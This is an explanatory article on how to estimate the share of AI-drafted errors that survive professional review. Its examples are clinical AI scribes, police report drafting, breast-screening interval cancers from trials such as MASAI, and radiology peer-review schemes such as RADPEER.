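# Measuring how many AI errors escape professional review

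## What an escaped error is and why records rarely show how many there are

Many professionals now approve work that an AI system prepared. Doctors sign clinic notes that software drafted from a recording of the visit, lawyers file briefs that a chatbot helped to write, medical reviewers at insurance companies rule on claims that an algorithm has recommended denying, and radiologists read scans that come with a computer's score. By signing off, the professional approves the output and takes responsibility for it, and institutions rely on this step as the main protection against the AI's mistakes. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, read 74 official documents bearing on AI scribes, the tools that draft clinical notes. The guidance written for scribes treats the machine's text as provisional until a clinician has reviewed it, but gives little detail on how anyone should support,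 observe or audit the review. The ordinary files of a hospital or a law firm rarely show how many mistakes get past the professional.

### One draft, six doctors

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 discharge notes that a language model had drafted. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians each finished a note from that draft. Five removed the invented procedures, and the least experienced physician left them in.

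The splint was an AI error, meaning an error already present in what the AI gave the reviewer. An AI error still present after sign-off is an escaped error, which is what the splint would become once the sixth physician signed. In routine use, the note would then enter the patient's record looking like a correct one. A colleague might see the bare wrist at a follow-up visit and question the note. Or the error might spread. Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *AI Scribe Safety* that a signed note is copied into later notes, summarised in referrals, and used in billing codes, registries and other AI tools. A false statement can look well supported after it has been copied a few times.

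The researchers knew about the sixth note because they had checked the drafts for errors. A log of sign-offs would have shown only six drafts and six approvals.

### Known errors and real ones

Five rates describe what happens between the draft and the discovery. The AI error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong when the reviewer receives them. The catch rate is the share of those AI errors that the reviewer corrects, and the miss rate is one minus the catch rate. (For the splint, the catch rate was five in six.) The escape rate divides escaped errors by all signed-off outputs, right and wrong together. Last comes the discovery rate, the share of escaped errors that anyone later finds and records. If each output counts simply as right or wrong, and a professional reviews every one, then

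known escapes = outputs × AI error rate × miss rate × discovery rate.

Take two hospitals that each sign 10,000 AI-drafted notes in a year.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an AI error | 500 (5% of notes) | 200 (2% of notes) |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 400 (80% of errors) | 190 (95% of errors) |
| Errors that escape | 100 | 10 |
| Escapes that someone discovers | 10 (10% of escapes) | 10 (all escapes) |
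| Escape rate | 1% | 0.1% |

Both hospitals know of ten bad notes, even though Hospital A has ten times as many in its files, so a count of known errors cannot establish the escape rate. It can only set a minimum: if all ten are AI errors, at least one signed note in a thousand is wrong. Trends in the count can also mislead. If Hospital A searches harder and finds 20 of its 100 escapes, its known errors double even though its notes are no worse. Recent notes also look cleaner than old ones because fewer people have had time to come across the mistakes in them.

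Filling in the missing factors from elsewhere, say an AI error rate from the vendor and a catch rate from a published experiment, is unreliable because the factors are not independent. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, also models the escape rate as the draft error rate times the chance that the check misses an error. The reviewer in the model knows how often the AI errs and decides how long to check by weighing that time against the time an escaped error would take to fix. Suppose that finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and putting right an escaped one takes 600. The best policy then leaves an escape rate of about 0.85%, whether the AI errs in 5% of drafts or in 2%. The reviewer checks the better AI less, so the miss rate rises from about 17% to about 42%. The escape rate stays exactly constant only under certain assumptions, and Lijo shows that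 it varies more under others, but the catch rate still depends on the reviewer and what they expect of the particular tool.

Lijo also tested this, but with a language model as the reviewer, so the result applies to people only by analogy. The reviewer checked 40 short financial briefs, twelve of which contained a wrong figure. It let none of the errors through when told the true error rate, 30%, but let nine through when told the rate was 3%, mostly because it had stopped looking for errors.

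### The same errors over different totals

Those nine briefs give an escape rate of 22.5% (nine of 40) and a miss rate of 75% (nine of 12). A summary saying "the reviewer missed 22.5%" would confuse the two and make the miss rate look less than a third of what it was.

A further total appears when people review only part of the output. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on checking the answers of language models, gives the conversion:

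error rate among unreviewed answers = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors selected for review) ÷ (1 − share of answers reviewed).

Suppose an AI gives 10,000 answers, 500 of them wrong, and staff review 2,000 answers that contain half of the errors. The other 250 errors are 50% of all errors, 2.5% of all answers, and 3.1% of the answers that went out unreviewed. Once the overall error rate and the amount of review are fixed, each of these figures determines the others, so a report that presents two of them as separate good results is counting one finding twice. A gain in one setting also doesn't carry over to another, because catching 80% of errors leaves 1% of outputs wrong if the AI errs 5% of the time, but 4% if it errs 20% of the time.

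Error rates for AI scribes are also hard to compare because they are reported in different units. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, found at least one verified error in 31.3% of 565 AI-written notes. An earlier annotation project, which they cite, found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in notes. If a note has 30 sentences and errors fall independently, that rate would put invented content in about 36% of notes. The two studies counted different things, so the near match means little. The same project measured omissions as a share of sentences in the *transcript*, and found a rate of 3.45%. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* reports both rates as shares of one pool of "nearly 13,000" sentences, alongside an "overall" error rate of 1–3% without a unit.

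The stage at which errors are counted matters as much as the unit. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports potentially serious errors in 5.3% of the notes that physicians rated. Those notes were drafts, so the figure is an AI error rate and doesn't show how many errors remained in the signed notes. Lijo objects that GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, also leaves this question open, because its estimates of time saved assume that the expert reviewer catches every error.

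### Disagreement and error

All of these rates require a way to tell wrong outputs from right ones. The reference standard is whatever the person counting takes as the truth, such as a recording of the consultation, a tissue sample, or the opinion of three senior colleagues. Sometimes it is available only later, as when a patient whose scan looked clear is diagnosed with cancer a year afterwards. A later event like this is called delayed ground truth.

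Often the only standard available for judging a professional's work is another professional's opinion, which measures disagreement rather than error. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, argues that the word "error" implies a correct answer that the radiologist should have reached, whereas many supposed errors are reasonable differences between careful practitioners, for which Brady prefers the term "discrepancy". Tissue or autopsy findings can prove some diagnoses, but reviewers rarely have them when they judge a report. In one study in Brady's review, three experienced radiologists at Massachusetts General Hospital reread 60 abdominal scans without knowing who had reported them first. They differed in a major way from their colleagues' reports 26% of the time, and from their own earlier reports 32% of the time.

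If a second reader disputes 8% of signed reports, the share that are wrong may be higher or lower than 8%. In some disputes the second reader is mistaken, and in others the image supports either reading. The count of disputes also misses any AI error that both readers accept.

Even when a later fact is firm, knowing it can distort the judgement of what an earlier reader should have seen. Brady cites a 1993 study of women with breast cancer whose earlier mammograms were still on file. Radiologists who reread those images without knowing about the later diagnosis found signs of cancer in 41% of them. Those who knew found signs in 75%. The images were the same, so a large part of the apparent miss rate came from hindsight.

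The error count also depends on how strict the standard is. Fox and colleagues used AI models to vet a long list of candidate errors. On a sample of their notes, they changed only the instruction, from strict to lenient, and the share of candidates that counted as errors rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes were faulty. There was a milder form of this problem in the discharge-note audit. It listed six omissions in the AI drafts, but 21 of the 36 notes that physicians had written by hand for the same cases left out the same item. Whether an omission that most doctors also make is an AI error depends on the purpose of the note, so whoever counts the errors has to decide beforehand whether to include it.

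### Whose error it was

A false statement in a signed document may have come from the AI or from the person who signed. Someone can check which only if the AI's original output was kept alongside the signed version. Axon's Draft One, for example, turns the audio from a police officer's body camera into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found that the software kept neither the first draft nor any later version. An Axon product manager had described this as a deliberate choice, to spare customers "disclosure headaches". Anyone who found a false statement in a finished report had to rely on the officer's memory to determine whether the AI had written it.

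Since January 2026, section 13663 of the California Penal Code has required police agencies to keep the AI's first draft for as long as they keep the signed report, along with a record of who used the AI and what footage it worked from. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a new setting that keeps original drafts. The setting is off by default, and the software still doesn't save any of the officer's intermediate edits.

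Comparing the AI draft with the final version shows what the reviewer changed, but many edits don't correct errors. Doctors in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described cutting wordy passages and replacing casual phrases to make the note read as professional. Axon lets an agency require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words before they submit, and moving words around counts as changing them. An unchanged draft is just as ambiguous, since the reviewer may have read it closely and found it right. Identifying errors also requires the source the AI worked from. This is clearest with omissions because, as Sorin and Klang note, nothing in the finished text marks what is missing. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, a study at a Melbourne hospital, collected the consultation transcript, the uncorrected AI note and the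 final note in the record.

With those, an auditor can distinguish three events that each lead to a signed document with an error in it. In a hypothetical case, a patient tells the doctor about a penicillin allergy.

- The AI is wrong and the reviewer agrees. The draft lists no allergies and the doctor signs it. This is an escaped error.
- The AI is right and the reviewer overrules it. The draft records the allergy, and the doctor, thinking of another patient, deletes it.
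- The reviewer adds a new error. The draft is correct throughout, and the doctor types in a drug that it did not mention, at the wrong dose.

Only the first belongs in the escape rate. Counting all faulty signed notes attributes all three to the AI, while counting how often reviewers change the AI's output credits them for the second. A reviewer may also spot a wrong dose and replace it with a different wrong dose. Lijo's experiment counted an error as caught only if the reviewer restored the true figure, which seems the right rule. For someone deciding whether to adopt a tool, the total number of errors may matter more than their source, so Lijo's main measure is broader than the escape rate. It subtracts the share of final documents that are faulty without AI from the share that are faulty with it. The result can be negative if the tool prevents more mistakes than it introduces.

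Selective verification also affects nearly all the evidence. It means checking only some outputs, chosen in a way related to whether they are wrong. People tend to check outputs that already look doubtful or that somebody complained about. The clinicians surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* verified about 70% of AI-drafted content on average, and may have concentrated on the passages they thought risky. When checking is selective, the error rate among checked outputs is a poor guide to the rate among the rest. A random audit, which is an independent check of randomly chosen signed outputs, is therefore much more useful than its size suggests.

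Seven kinds of evidence get around some of these obstacles. When a cancer appears after a normal breast screening result, the AI and the radiologists may have misjudged the scan. Radiology departments have a second doctor reread some signed reports and record the disagreements. On appeal, someone new reviews an insurance denial and may overturn it. Review software logs dwell time, the time a reviewer spent on an item before sign-off, and a few seconds can be too short to read it properly. Researchers plant errors in AI-drafted replies to patients and count how many the doctors send. For clinical notes, auditors can compare the recording of a visit with the draft and the signed version. Anyone with a database can look for fabricated citations in finished documents by checking whether each citation leads to a real source.

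## Breast screening: cancers that appear after a normal result

Breast screening programmes invite women who have no symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, usually every one to three years. Radiologists read the images and either recall the woman for more tests or give her a normal result. A small number of women with a normal result have an interval cancer, which is a breast cancer diagnosed before their next screening appointment.

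Interval cancers are the best-developed delayed ground truth for decisions that people make with AI. A biopsy establishes whether the woman has cancer, so the count doesn't depend on one radiologist's opinion of another's reading. Cancer registries record the diagnosis whether or not anybody suspects a mistake at screening, and programmes were counting these cancers long before they used AI. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) found that most studies of two-yearly screening reported between 8 and 21 interval cancers per 10,000 screens.

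When cancer is diagnosed after a normal screening result, the AI may have missed it and the radiologist may have signed off on the error. The cancer may also have been too small to see at the time, or the radiologist may have dismissed a correct warning from the AI. The diagnosis alone doesn't show which of these happened.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial whose final results Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, the standard practice. In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score. Lower-risk mammograms went to one radiologist and higher-risk ones to two,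 and the software marked suspicious areas for them. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The researchers then waited two years. After excluding 19 women, they counted 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 among 52,872 in the control group (1.76 per 1,000).

The trial mainly aimed to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse than standard reading. The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the data had to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above the control group's. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the control group's was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit of 1.18 is below 1.20, so the trial narrowly met its target.

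The study did not show a reduction in interval cancers. The confidence interval includes 1, which means no difference, and extends to an 18% increase. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports the same result in absolute terms, as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. If the two ways of reading were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten. Lund University nevertheless announced "fewer missed cancer cases". Gommers and colleagues were more careful. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) quotes their statement that the study "was not powered to show superiority". The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), but the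 researchers presented these differences as descriptive only.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, differed more clearly: 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without (p = 0.031). Nobody knows how many women in each group had cancer on the day of their mammogram, so researchers use the cancers that have come to light:

sensitivity = screen-detected cancers ÷ (screen-detected cancers + interval cancers).

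The published figures imply about 338 screen-detected cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. Sensitivity was therefore 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5% in the AI group and 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8% in the control group.

Most of this gain comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Even with 93 interval cancers, the same number as the control group, the AI group would have had a sensitivity of 78.4%. The AI group had 420 known cancers and the control group had 355, although random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of women with cancer. Some of the 65 extra cancers probably have counterparts in the control group that nobody has found yet. Others may be growing so slowly that they would never have made the woman ill. Both sensitivity figures probably overestimate the share of all cancers that screening detected, because they leave out cancers that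 remained hidden throughout the follow-up.

The extra detections came without an increase in false alarms. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

### Why 82 interval cancers are not 82 AI errors

MASAI compared two ways of working. In the AI group the software and one or two radiologists all contributed to the result, so an interval cancer could have come about in several ways:

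- The cancer was not visible on the mammogram, so neither the AI nor the radiologist misread it.
- The cancer was visible, the AI gave a low score and the radiologist passed the image. This is an escaped AI error.
- The AI marked the cancer and the radiologists dismissed the mark. The AI was right and the people overruled it.
- The AI gave a high score because of a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast. The radiologists correctly dismissed the spot and overlooked the cancer. The high score looks like a good warning, but the AI had missed the cancer too.

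The rate of 1.55 per 1,000 combines all of these, while the control group's 1.76 includes misses by radiologists who had no AI. The difference between the two rates is the net effect of changing the workflow, much like Lijo's main measure. An AI whose errors often escape can still do well in such a trial if it also helps radiologists find cancers they would otherwise have overlooked, so the trial's result does not measure the escape rate.

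### Going back to the images

To count escaped errors, radiologists have to re-examine the mammogram taken before the diagnosis. They usually sort interval cancers into three groups. A cancer is *missed*, or a false negative, if it was visible enough on the earlier image that the woman should have been recalled. It showed *minimal signs* if the image contained something subtle that a competent reader could reasonably have judged normal. It is a *true interval* cancer, or a true negative, if the image showed nothing that called for action. Some programmes put occult cancers in a separate group. These don't show on a mammogram even at diagnosis.

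Lång, Hofvind and colleagues sorted 429 Swedish cases in this way (*Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, 2021). Moshina, Larsen and colleagues reviewed 46 cases from Bergen in Norway (*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, 2026). The programme there used tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in thin layers. Subelack, Morant and colleagues reviewed 119 Swiss cases (*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, 2025). They lacked the images from the time of diagnosis that the standard categories require, so they asked only whether a panel would now recommend more tests. Kilburn-Toppin, Rothwell and colleagues used the British categories (*A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers*,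 2026). These are 1 (normal or benign appearance), 2 (visible with hindsight but difficult to perceive) and 3 (clearly malignant).

| Review | Cancers | Missed | Minimal signs | Nothing calling for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lång and colleagues, Sweden | 429 | 13% | 26% | 61% |
| Moshina and colleagues, Norway | 46 | 17% | 41% | 41% |
| Subelack and colleagues, Switzerland | 119 | 31% "potentially missed" | not separated | 69% |
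| Kilburn-Toppin and colleagues, UK | 225 | 13%, including minimal signs | counted as missed | 87% |

The Swedish and British figures are both 13%, but the two studies define missed cancers differently. The British researchers counted categories 2 and 3 as missed, and nearly all of these 29 cases were in category 2, which resembles the Swedish minimal-signs group. The Swedish share would be 39% if that group were also counted as missed. The Norwegian reviewers divided cases with minimal signs into ten with a subtle finding that would not necessarily justify a recall and nine with a non-specific finding that would not justify one. Counting the ten as missed would raise the Norwegian share from 17% to 39%.

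*Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* distinguishes cancers missed through misperception, where the radiologist doesn't see the lesion, from those missed through misinterpretation, where the radiologist sees it and judges it harmless. Cancers can also be missed because the tests after a recall were inadequate. Of the 37 potentially missed Swiss cancers, 15 were in women the programme had investigated further at the time, some with a biopsy. In those cases, an AI warning on the mammogram might have made no difference.

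The radiologists in these four programmes had read the mammograms without AI, so their misses were not escaped AI errors. Three of the research teams later ran an AI on the images, which shows what the software would have flagged but not how a radiologist would have responded. In the Norwegian review, the AI put its strongest mark on the cancer in five of the eight missed cases. In the other three, both the radiologists and the software had missed a cancer that reviewers later called obvious. The Swiss AI gave a score of 50 or more out of 100 to 51% of the potentially missed cancers, but to only 13.4% of those the reviewers could not see. According to the vendor's reference data, 13.4% of women without cancer also score that high, so at this threshold the software was no better than chance at detecting the cancers that reviewers could not see.

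### A series with the AI in use

*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to counting escaped AI errors, because the radiologists in the study had the AI's output when they decided. The study followed 24,427 screening mammograms at a US academic centre where one radiologist reads each examination. The radiologists detected 187 cancers at screening, and another 18 were found within a year of a normal result.

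The AI had rated ten of those 18 examinations as intermediate or elevated risk. In seven of the ten, it had marked a part of the breast away from the cancer. In the other three, it had marked the cancer correctly, but the radiologist had still passed the image.

The other 15 cancers, or 0.6 per 1,000 mammograms, are the candidates for escaped AI errors. The AI also failed to mark 15 of the 187 cancers that radiologists detected. It therefore left 30 known cancers unmarked, and radiologists recalled the woman in half of those cases, a rough catch rate of 50%.

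That 50% could be too high or too low. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) found nine of the 18 later cancers, in women who were having extra scans because of their high risk, and some of those tumours may not have been visible on a mammogram. The catch rate would be higher if those tumours were left out, and lower if it included cancers that nobody had found within the year. The result also depends on what counts as an AI error, because the software produces a score rather than a yes-or-no answer. If only an "elevated" rating counts as a warning, the AI missed 17 of the 18 cancers. If an "intermediate" rating is enough, and the position of the mark doesn't matter, it missed eight.

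### What the reviewers know

Radiologists always classify interval cancers by looking back at an old image, usually knowing that cancer followed. Brady's example of mammograms reread with and without the later diagnosis showed how strongly this knowledge can affect what people see. Houssami and Hunter describe a pilot study of the same effect in screening. Radiologists who knew they were reviewing interval cancers classed more of them as visible than did colleagues who read the images during routine work, unaware that they had been added.

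Radiologists also disagree with their own earlier decisions. Godden, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Screening mammographic interval cancer review*, looked at 85 instances in which a British reader had passed a mammogram and later helped review it. In 53, the reader now wanted to recall the woman. That proportion overstates the general effect of hindsight, because the researchers included only cancers that the review had already judged visible. In the other 32 instances, the reader would have passed the image again even though at least two colleagues would not.

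Studies differ in how much they limit hindsight. Lång and colleagues had their reviewers examine the screening image before the image from the time of diagnosis, although the reviewers knew that every case was an interval cancer. Subelack and colleagues mixed in 90 normal mammograms and did not tell reviewers where the tumours were. The Norwegian reviewers of the 46 tomosynthesis cases had all the information, including the biopsy site and the pathology report. They still labelled a smaller share of cancers as missed than the Swiss reviewers did, despite hindsight that would be expected to raise that share. This is probably because they reserved the label for obvious findings.

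An earlier Norwegian study better separates the effect of hindsight from the effect of how strictly a missed cancer is defined. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* (Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues, 2024), five outside radiologists read 239 examinations without knowing the outcomes, including 110 from women later diagnosed with cancer. At least two of the five gave the cancer site a suspicion score of 2 or more out of 5 in 41 of the 110 (37%). But at least two also gave such a score to 43 of the 90 examinations (48%) from women with no cancer at either that screening round or the next. A low suspicion score from a blinded reader is therefore weak evidence that a cancer was missed, since acting on such scores would mean recalling large numbers of healthy women. When the same radiologists reviewed the cancer cases with full information, and had to agree that the finding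 was obvious, they classified only 18 of the 110 as missed, so the stricter definition outweighed any effect of hindsight.

Even without hindsight, experts would disagree about some cases. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked 14 radiologists to assess 26 cancers that either an AI or human readers had missed. Their agreement on features such as visibility and likelihood of malignancy was below 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When only two or three reviewers judge which cancers were missed, a different panel could easily have produced a different share.

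Lång and colleagues raise the possibility of using AI to classify interval cancers, since the outcome would not influence the software's classification. For measuring escaped AI errors, this would be circular if the same software did both the screening and the classifying, because it would tend to classify the cancers it had missed as invisible.

### Missed cancers that never become interval cancers

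Besides including many cancers that were not errors, a count of interval cancers leaves out many errors. A slow-growing tumour that everyone overlooks may cause no symptoms before the next appointment, when a radiologist finds it and the programme records a success. In the earlier Norwegian study, this happened with 17 of the 18 cancers that the informed reviewers called missed, so an audit confined to interval cancers would have found only one of them. The study was small and drew on 91 next-round cancers but only 19 interval cancers, so the proportion will differ elsewhere.

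The remedy is to review the previous mammograms of women whose cancer is found at the next round. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis* describes how two radiologists in the Netherlands independently reviewed these mammograms for every such woman to decide whether the tumour was already visible and should have led to a recall.

Another approach is to count a wider range of bad outcomes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a trial of 1,315 women with normal mammograms whom an AI had rated as high risk. Its main outcome was "early detection failure", defined as an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm, or cancer that had reached the lymph nodes. A large tumour found at the next routine screen therefore counts as a failure, although it may have grown quickly from something nobody could have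 seen. Over 27 months there were 26.1 failures per 1,000 women who had no extra scan and 4.8 per 1,000 among those offered MRI. The difference shows how many cancers can remain in a group of women with normal results, but it is not a count of reading errors, because MRI shows cancers that mammograms don't.

Interval cancers can also go unrecorded. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that local databases at British screening services could be incomplete, so the study added known interval cancers until each service's sample matched its rate in the national system. Ambinder and colleagues relied on their own institution's health records, which may not show a cancer that another hospital diagnosed. So even this ground truth misses some cancers, and the loss matters most where women change hospital or insurer.

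The length of follow-up also affects the count. British women wait three years between screens, and Kilburn-Toppin and colleagues included cancers diagnosed up to 40 months after a normal result. Of their 260 interval cancers, 129 appeared in the third year. Stopping after two years would have reduced the count to about half, and stopping after one year, as in the US series, would have reduced it to 53. A longer window also includes more tumours that did not exist at the time of the mammogram. In the Norwegian tomosynthesis review, 17 of the 19 true negatives were diagnosed in the second year.

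### The wait for an answer

MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. By then, Lund University reported, many Swedish regions had already begun to introduce AI-supported screening. The software had also changed. The trial used version 1.7.0 of Transpara, while the Norwegian team reviewing old tomosynthesis images used version 2.1.0-A. Lång and colleagues had the same problem in 2021. Before their paper appeared, the developer replaced the version they had tested.

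Researchers can run a new version of the AI on stored mammograms whose outcomes they already know, which takes far less time than a trial. This gives the new version's error rate but not its escape rate, because no radiologist has made a decision on those images with the new version's marks on the screen. Old images may also be unusable. The Swiss team had 242 suitable cases, but their AI could process only 119, because the rest came from machines it did not support.

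Interval cancers are also too rare for quick monitoring. At MASAI's rate, a service that screens 10,000 women a year with AI would expect 15 or 16. Chance alone would move the yearly count between about 8 and 23, so an increase of a fifth, to 18 or 19, would be indistinguishable from chance variation. In November 2026 England launched a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, as CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports. That is enough women to detect much smaller differences than MASAI could. But if recruitment runs until late 2029 and the researchers count interval cancers over the usual British window of 40 months, the count will not be complete until early 2033.

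Few other professional decisions are followed up even this well. An overlooked cancer usually keeps growing until somebody finds it, and the diagnosis goes into a register that the original radiologist does not control. A wrong sentence in a clinic note may never lead to a traceable event. When an insurer refuses a treatment, the refusal can prevent anyone from learning how the patient would have done with it. Most radiology outside screening also lacks a fixed next appointment and a register of later diagnoses, so departments often ask a second radiologist to read the same scan instead.

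## Radiology peer review: second readings of signed reports

A second reading can check a signed report much sooner than a cancer registry can. The scan stays on file, so another radiologist can judge the next day whether the report was right. Departments set up these checks to monitor radiologists rather than software, and American radiologists had been scoring one another's reports for years before AI began to draft them. The checks measure how often radiologists disagree, and estimating an error rate from that requires several assumptions.

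### How RADPEER works

The most widely used scheme in the United States is RADPEER, run by the American College of Radiology. When a patient returns for another chest scan, for example, the radiologist opens the previous one for comparison and forms an opinion of the colleague's earlier report. According to *RADPEER*, the College's introduction to the scheme, scoring that earlier report counts as a peer review, so the radiologist has no extra scan to interpret.

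The American College of Radiology's *Radpeer Data Dictionary* sets out the scale, which combines how excusable a mistake was with how likely it was to matter to the patient. The examples below come from the College's *RADPEER User Instructions*.

| Score | Meaning | Example of a missed finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer agrees with the report | |
| 2a | Understandable miss, unlikely to matter | An old, healed fracture |
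| 2b | Understandable miss, likely to matter | A subtle 1.5 cm mass in the pancreas |
| 3a | Most radiologists should get it right, unlikely to matter | A 3 cm thyroid mass on a chest CT |
| 3b | Most radiologists should get it right, likely to matter | A small bleed on the surface of the brain |

False alarms count as errors too. In one example of a 3b, a radiologist mistook a skin fold for a collapsed lung in a newborn, who then had a chest tube put in.

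The software holds back scores of 2b and above until the department's chair or a committee has reviewed them, and the committee can change them. The American College of Radiology then pools the scores into summaries for each physician, each group and all participants. The College sets no minimum number of reviews per physician. It also collects no protected health information, so nobody can match the national data to patients' later diagnoses.

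The data file records the type of scan, the body part and whether the mistake was in perception, interpretation or communication. It has no field for AI, so the pooled data can't show whether a mistake began in an AI draft.

### Why reviewers nearly always agree

RADPEER covers only patients who come back for another scan of the same area, so it misses anyone who is wrongly told that a scan was clear and then goes to a different hospital.

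Reviewers can also avoid awkward cases. At Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts, software offered each radiologist two random cases a day, but radiologists could skip a case by closing it. Jennifer Broder, who was in charge of radiology quality there, told Orenstein in *Peerless Review* that many people opted out, especially if the case was hard or contained a mistake. The department therefore lost many of the cases it most needed to count, even though it drew them at random.

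The reviewer usually knows who wrote the earlier report, and the author may be a friend or the head of the department. At Lahey, 99% of the scores were 1, although Broder was sure that her colleagues made mistakes more than 1% of the time. Radiologists who received any other score worried about who would see it. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* notes that some critics of RADPEER blame its low disagreement rates on reluctance to criticise colleagues. In a survey by the American College of Radiology, a third of respondents admitted their own practice under-reported disagreements.

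Hindsight has the opposite effect. A tumour is easier to find on the old scan when the reviewer also has the newer one open, where the tumour has doubled in size.

Then there are mistakes that both radiologists make. If the reviewer overlooks the same nodule, the report gets a 1 and the error counts as a success. In a French study of 177 trauma patients, a second reader found missed injuries in 85 of them but also overlooked injuries in 14. Some of this overlap comes from the written report itself. Brady cites an analysis of 1,269 radiology errors in which 6% arose because the radiologist relied uncritically on what an earlier report said. A peer reviewer with the signed report on the screen faces the same temptation. AI could add to the problem if the software that drafted the old report also drafts the new one, since it may leave out the same finding both times. (Statisticians can estimate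 what two readers both missed from how far their findings overlap, but the simplest method assumes that they miss things independently.)

Reviewers may also report more disagreements when colleagues disagree with them. At one American hospital, researchers followed 13 neuroradiologists for two years. Software assigned them colleagues' reports from the previous 24 hours and hid each radiologist's name from the other. The radiologists recorded 486 disagreements. For each disagreement a radiologist received in a half-month, the number he or she submitted in that same period rose by 14% (95% confidence interval 8% to 21%). The effect was gone by the next half-month.

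The researchers suspected retaliation because the link was statistically significant for trivial criticisms but not for serious ones. That reasoning is weak, since the estimated effect of a serious criticism was twice as large, and it missed significance because serious criticisms were rarer and the estimate was imprecise. Workload could also explain the pattern, since someone who works more days in a fortnight both writes and reviews more reports. Or the criticism may have made people more careful. Whichever explanation is right, the number of recorded errors rose for reasons unrelated to the reports under review.

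### Rates from 1% to 30%

The usual estimate of the error rate in daily practice is 3–5% (Brady). Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review*, examined 46 studies outside screening and found discrepancy rates from 0.4% to 22%. Merritt and Baram-Clothier, in *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review*, report significant errors in 3.5% of more than 12,600 readings by 42 radiologists. They say rates from external review are up to ten times those from internal RADPEER reviews. The American Medical Foundation for Peer Review and Education, which carried out the reviews and published the summary, has an interest in showing that external review finds more errors.

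McEnery, Riley and Steele, in *Comparison of Error Detection Rates in Mandatory vs. Voluntary Professional Peer Review*, compared two ways of choosing cases at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. In the mandatory system, software picked an earlier scan and prompted the radiologist to score it before finishing the current report. In the voluntary system, radiologists chose which scans to score.

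| Source | How the cases were chosen and read | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| McEnery and colleagues, mandatory | Software assigned the case to a colleague | 1.11% (any disagreement) |
| McEnery and colleagues, voluntary | The colleague chose the case | 2.37% (any disagreement) |
| Brady | General estimate for daily practice | 3–5% |
| Merritt and Baram-Clothier | Outside panel read random cases | 3.5% (significant errors) |
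| Geijer and Geijer | 46 double-reading studies | 0.4–22% |
| *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* | Blinded research studies | Up to 30% or more |

Selection lowered the rate at Lahey, where people skipped cases with mistakes, but raised it in Houston. McEnery and colleagues suggest that radiologists will interrupt their work to record a disagreement but seldom bother to record that a colleague was right. The gap between voluntary and mandatory cases was wider for serious mistakes. On the older version of the scale then in use, which went up to 4, reviewers gave a 3b or 4b to 0.55% of the voluntary cases and 0.11% of the mandatory ones. An outsider who saw only the final percentages could not tell whether selection had raised or lowered them.

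The mandatory scores in Houston also somewhat support the tenfold claim. Reviewers there gave a 3 or 4 to 0.35% of reports, a tenth of the 3.5% that Merritt and Baram-Clothier found using roughly similar categories. But the two projects covered different hospitals and patients, and practices may commission an external review because they already have doubts about a radiologist.

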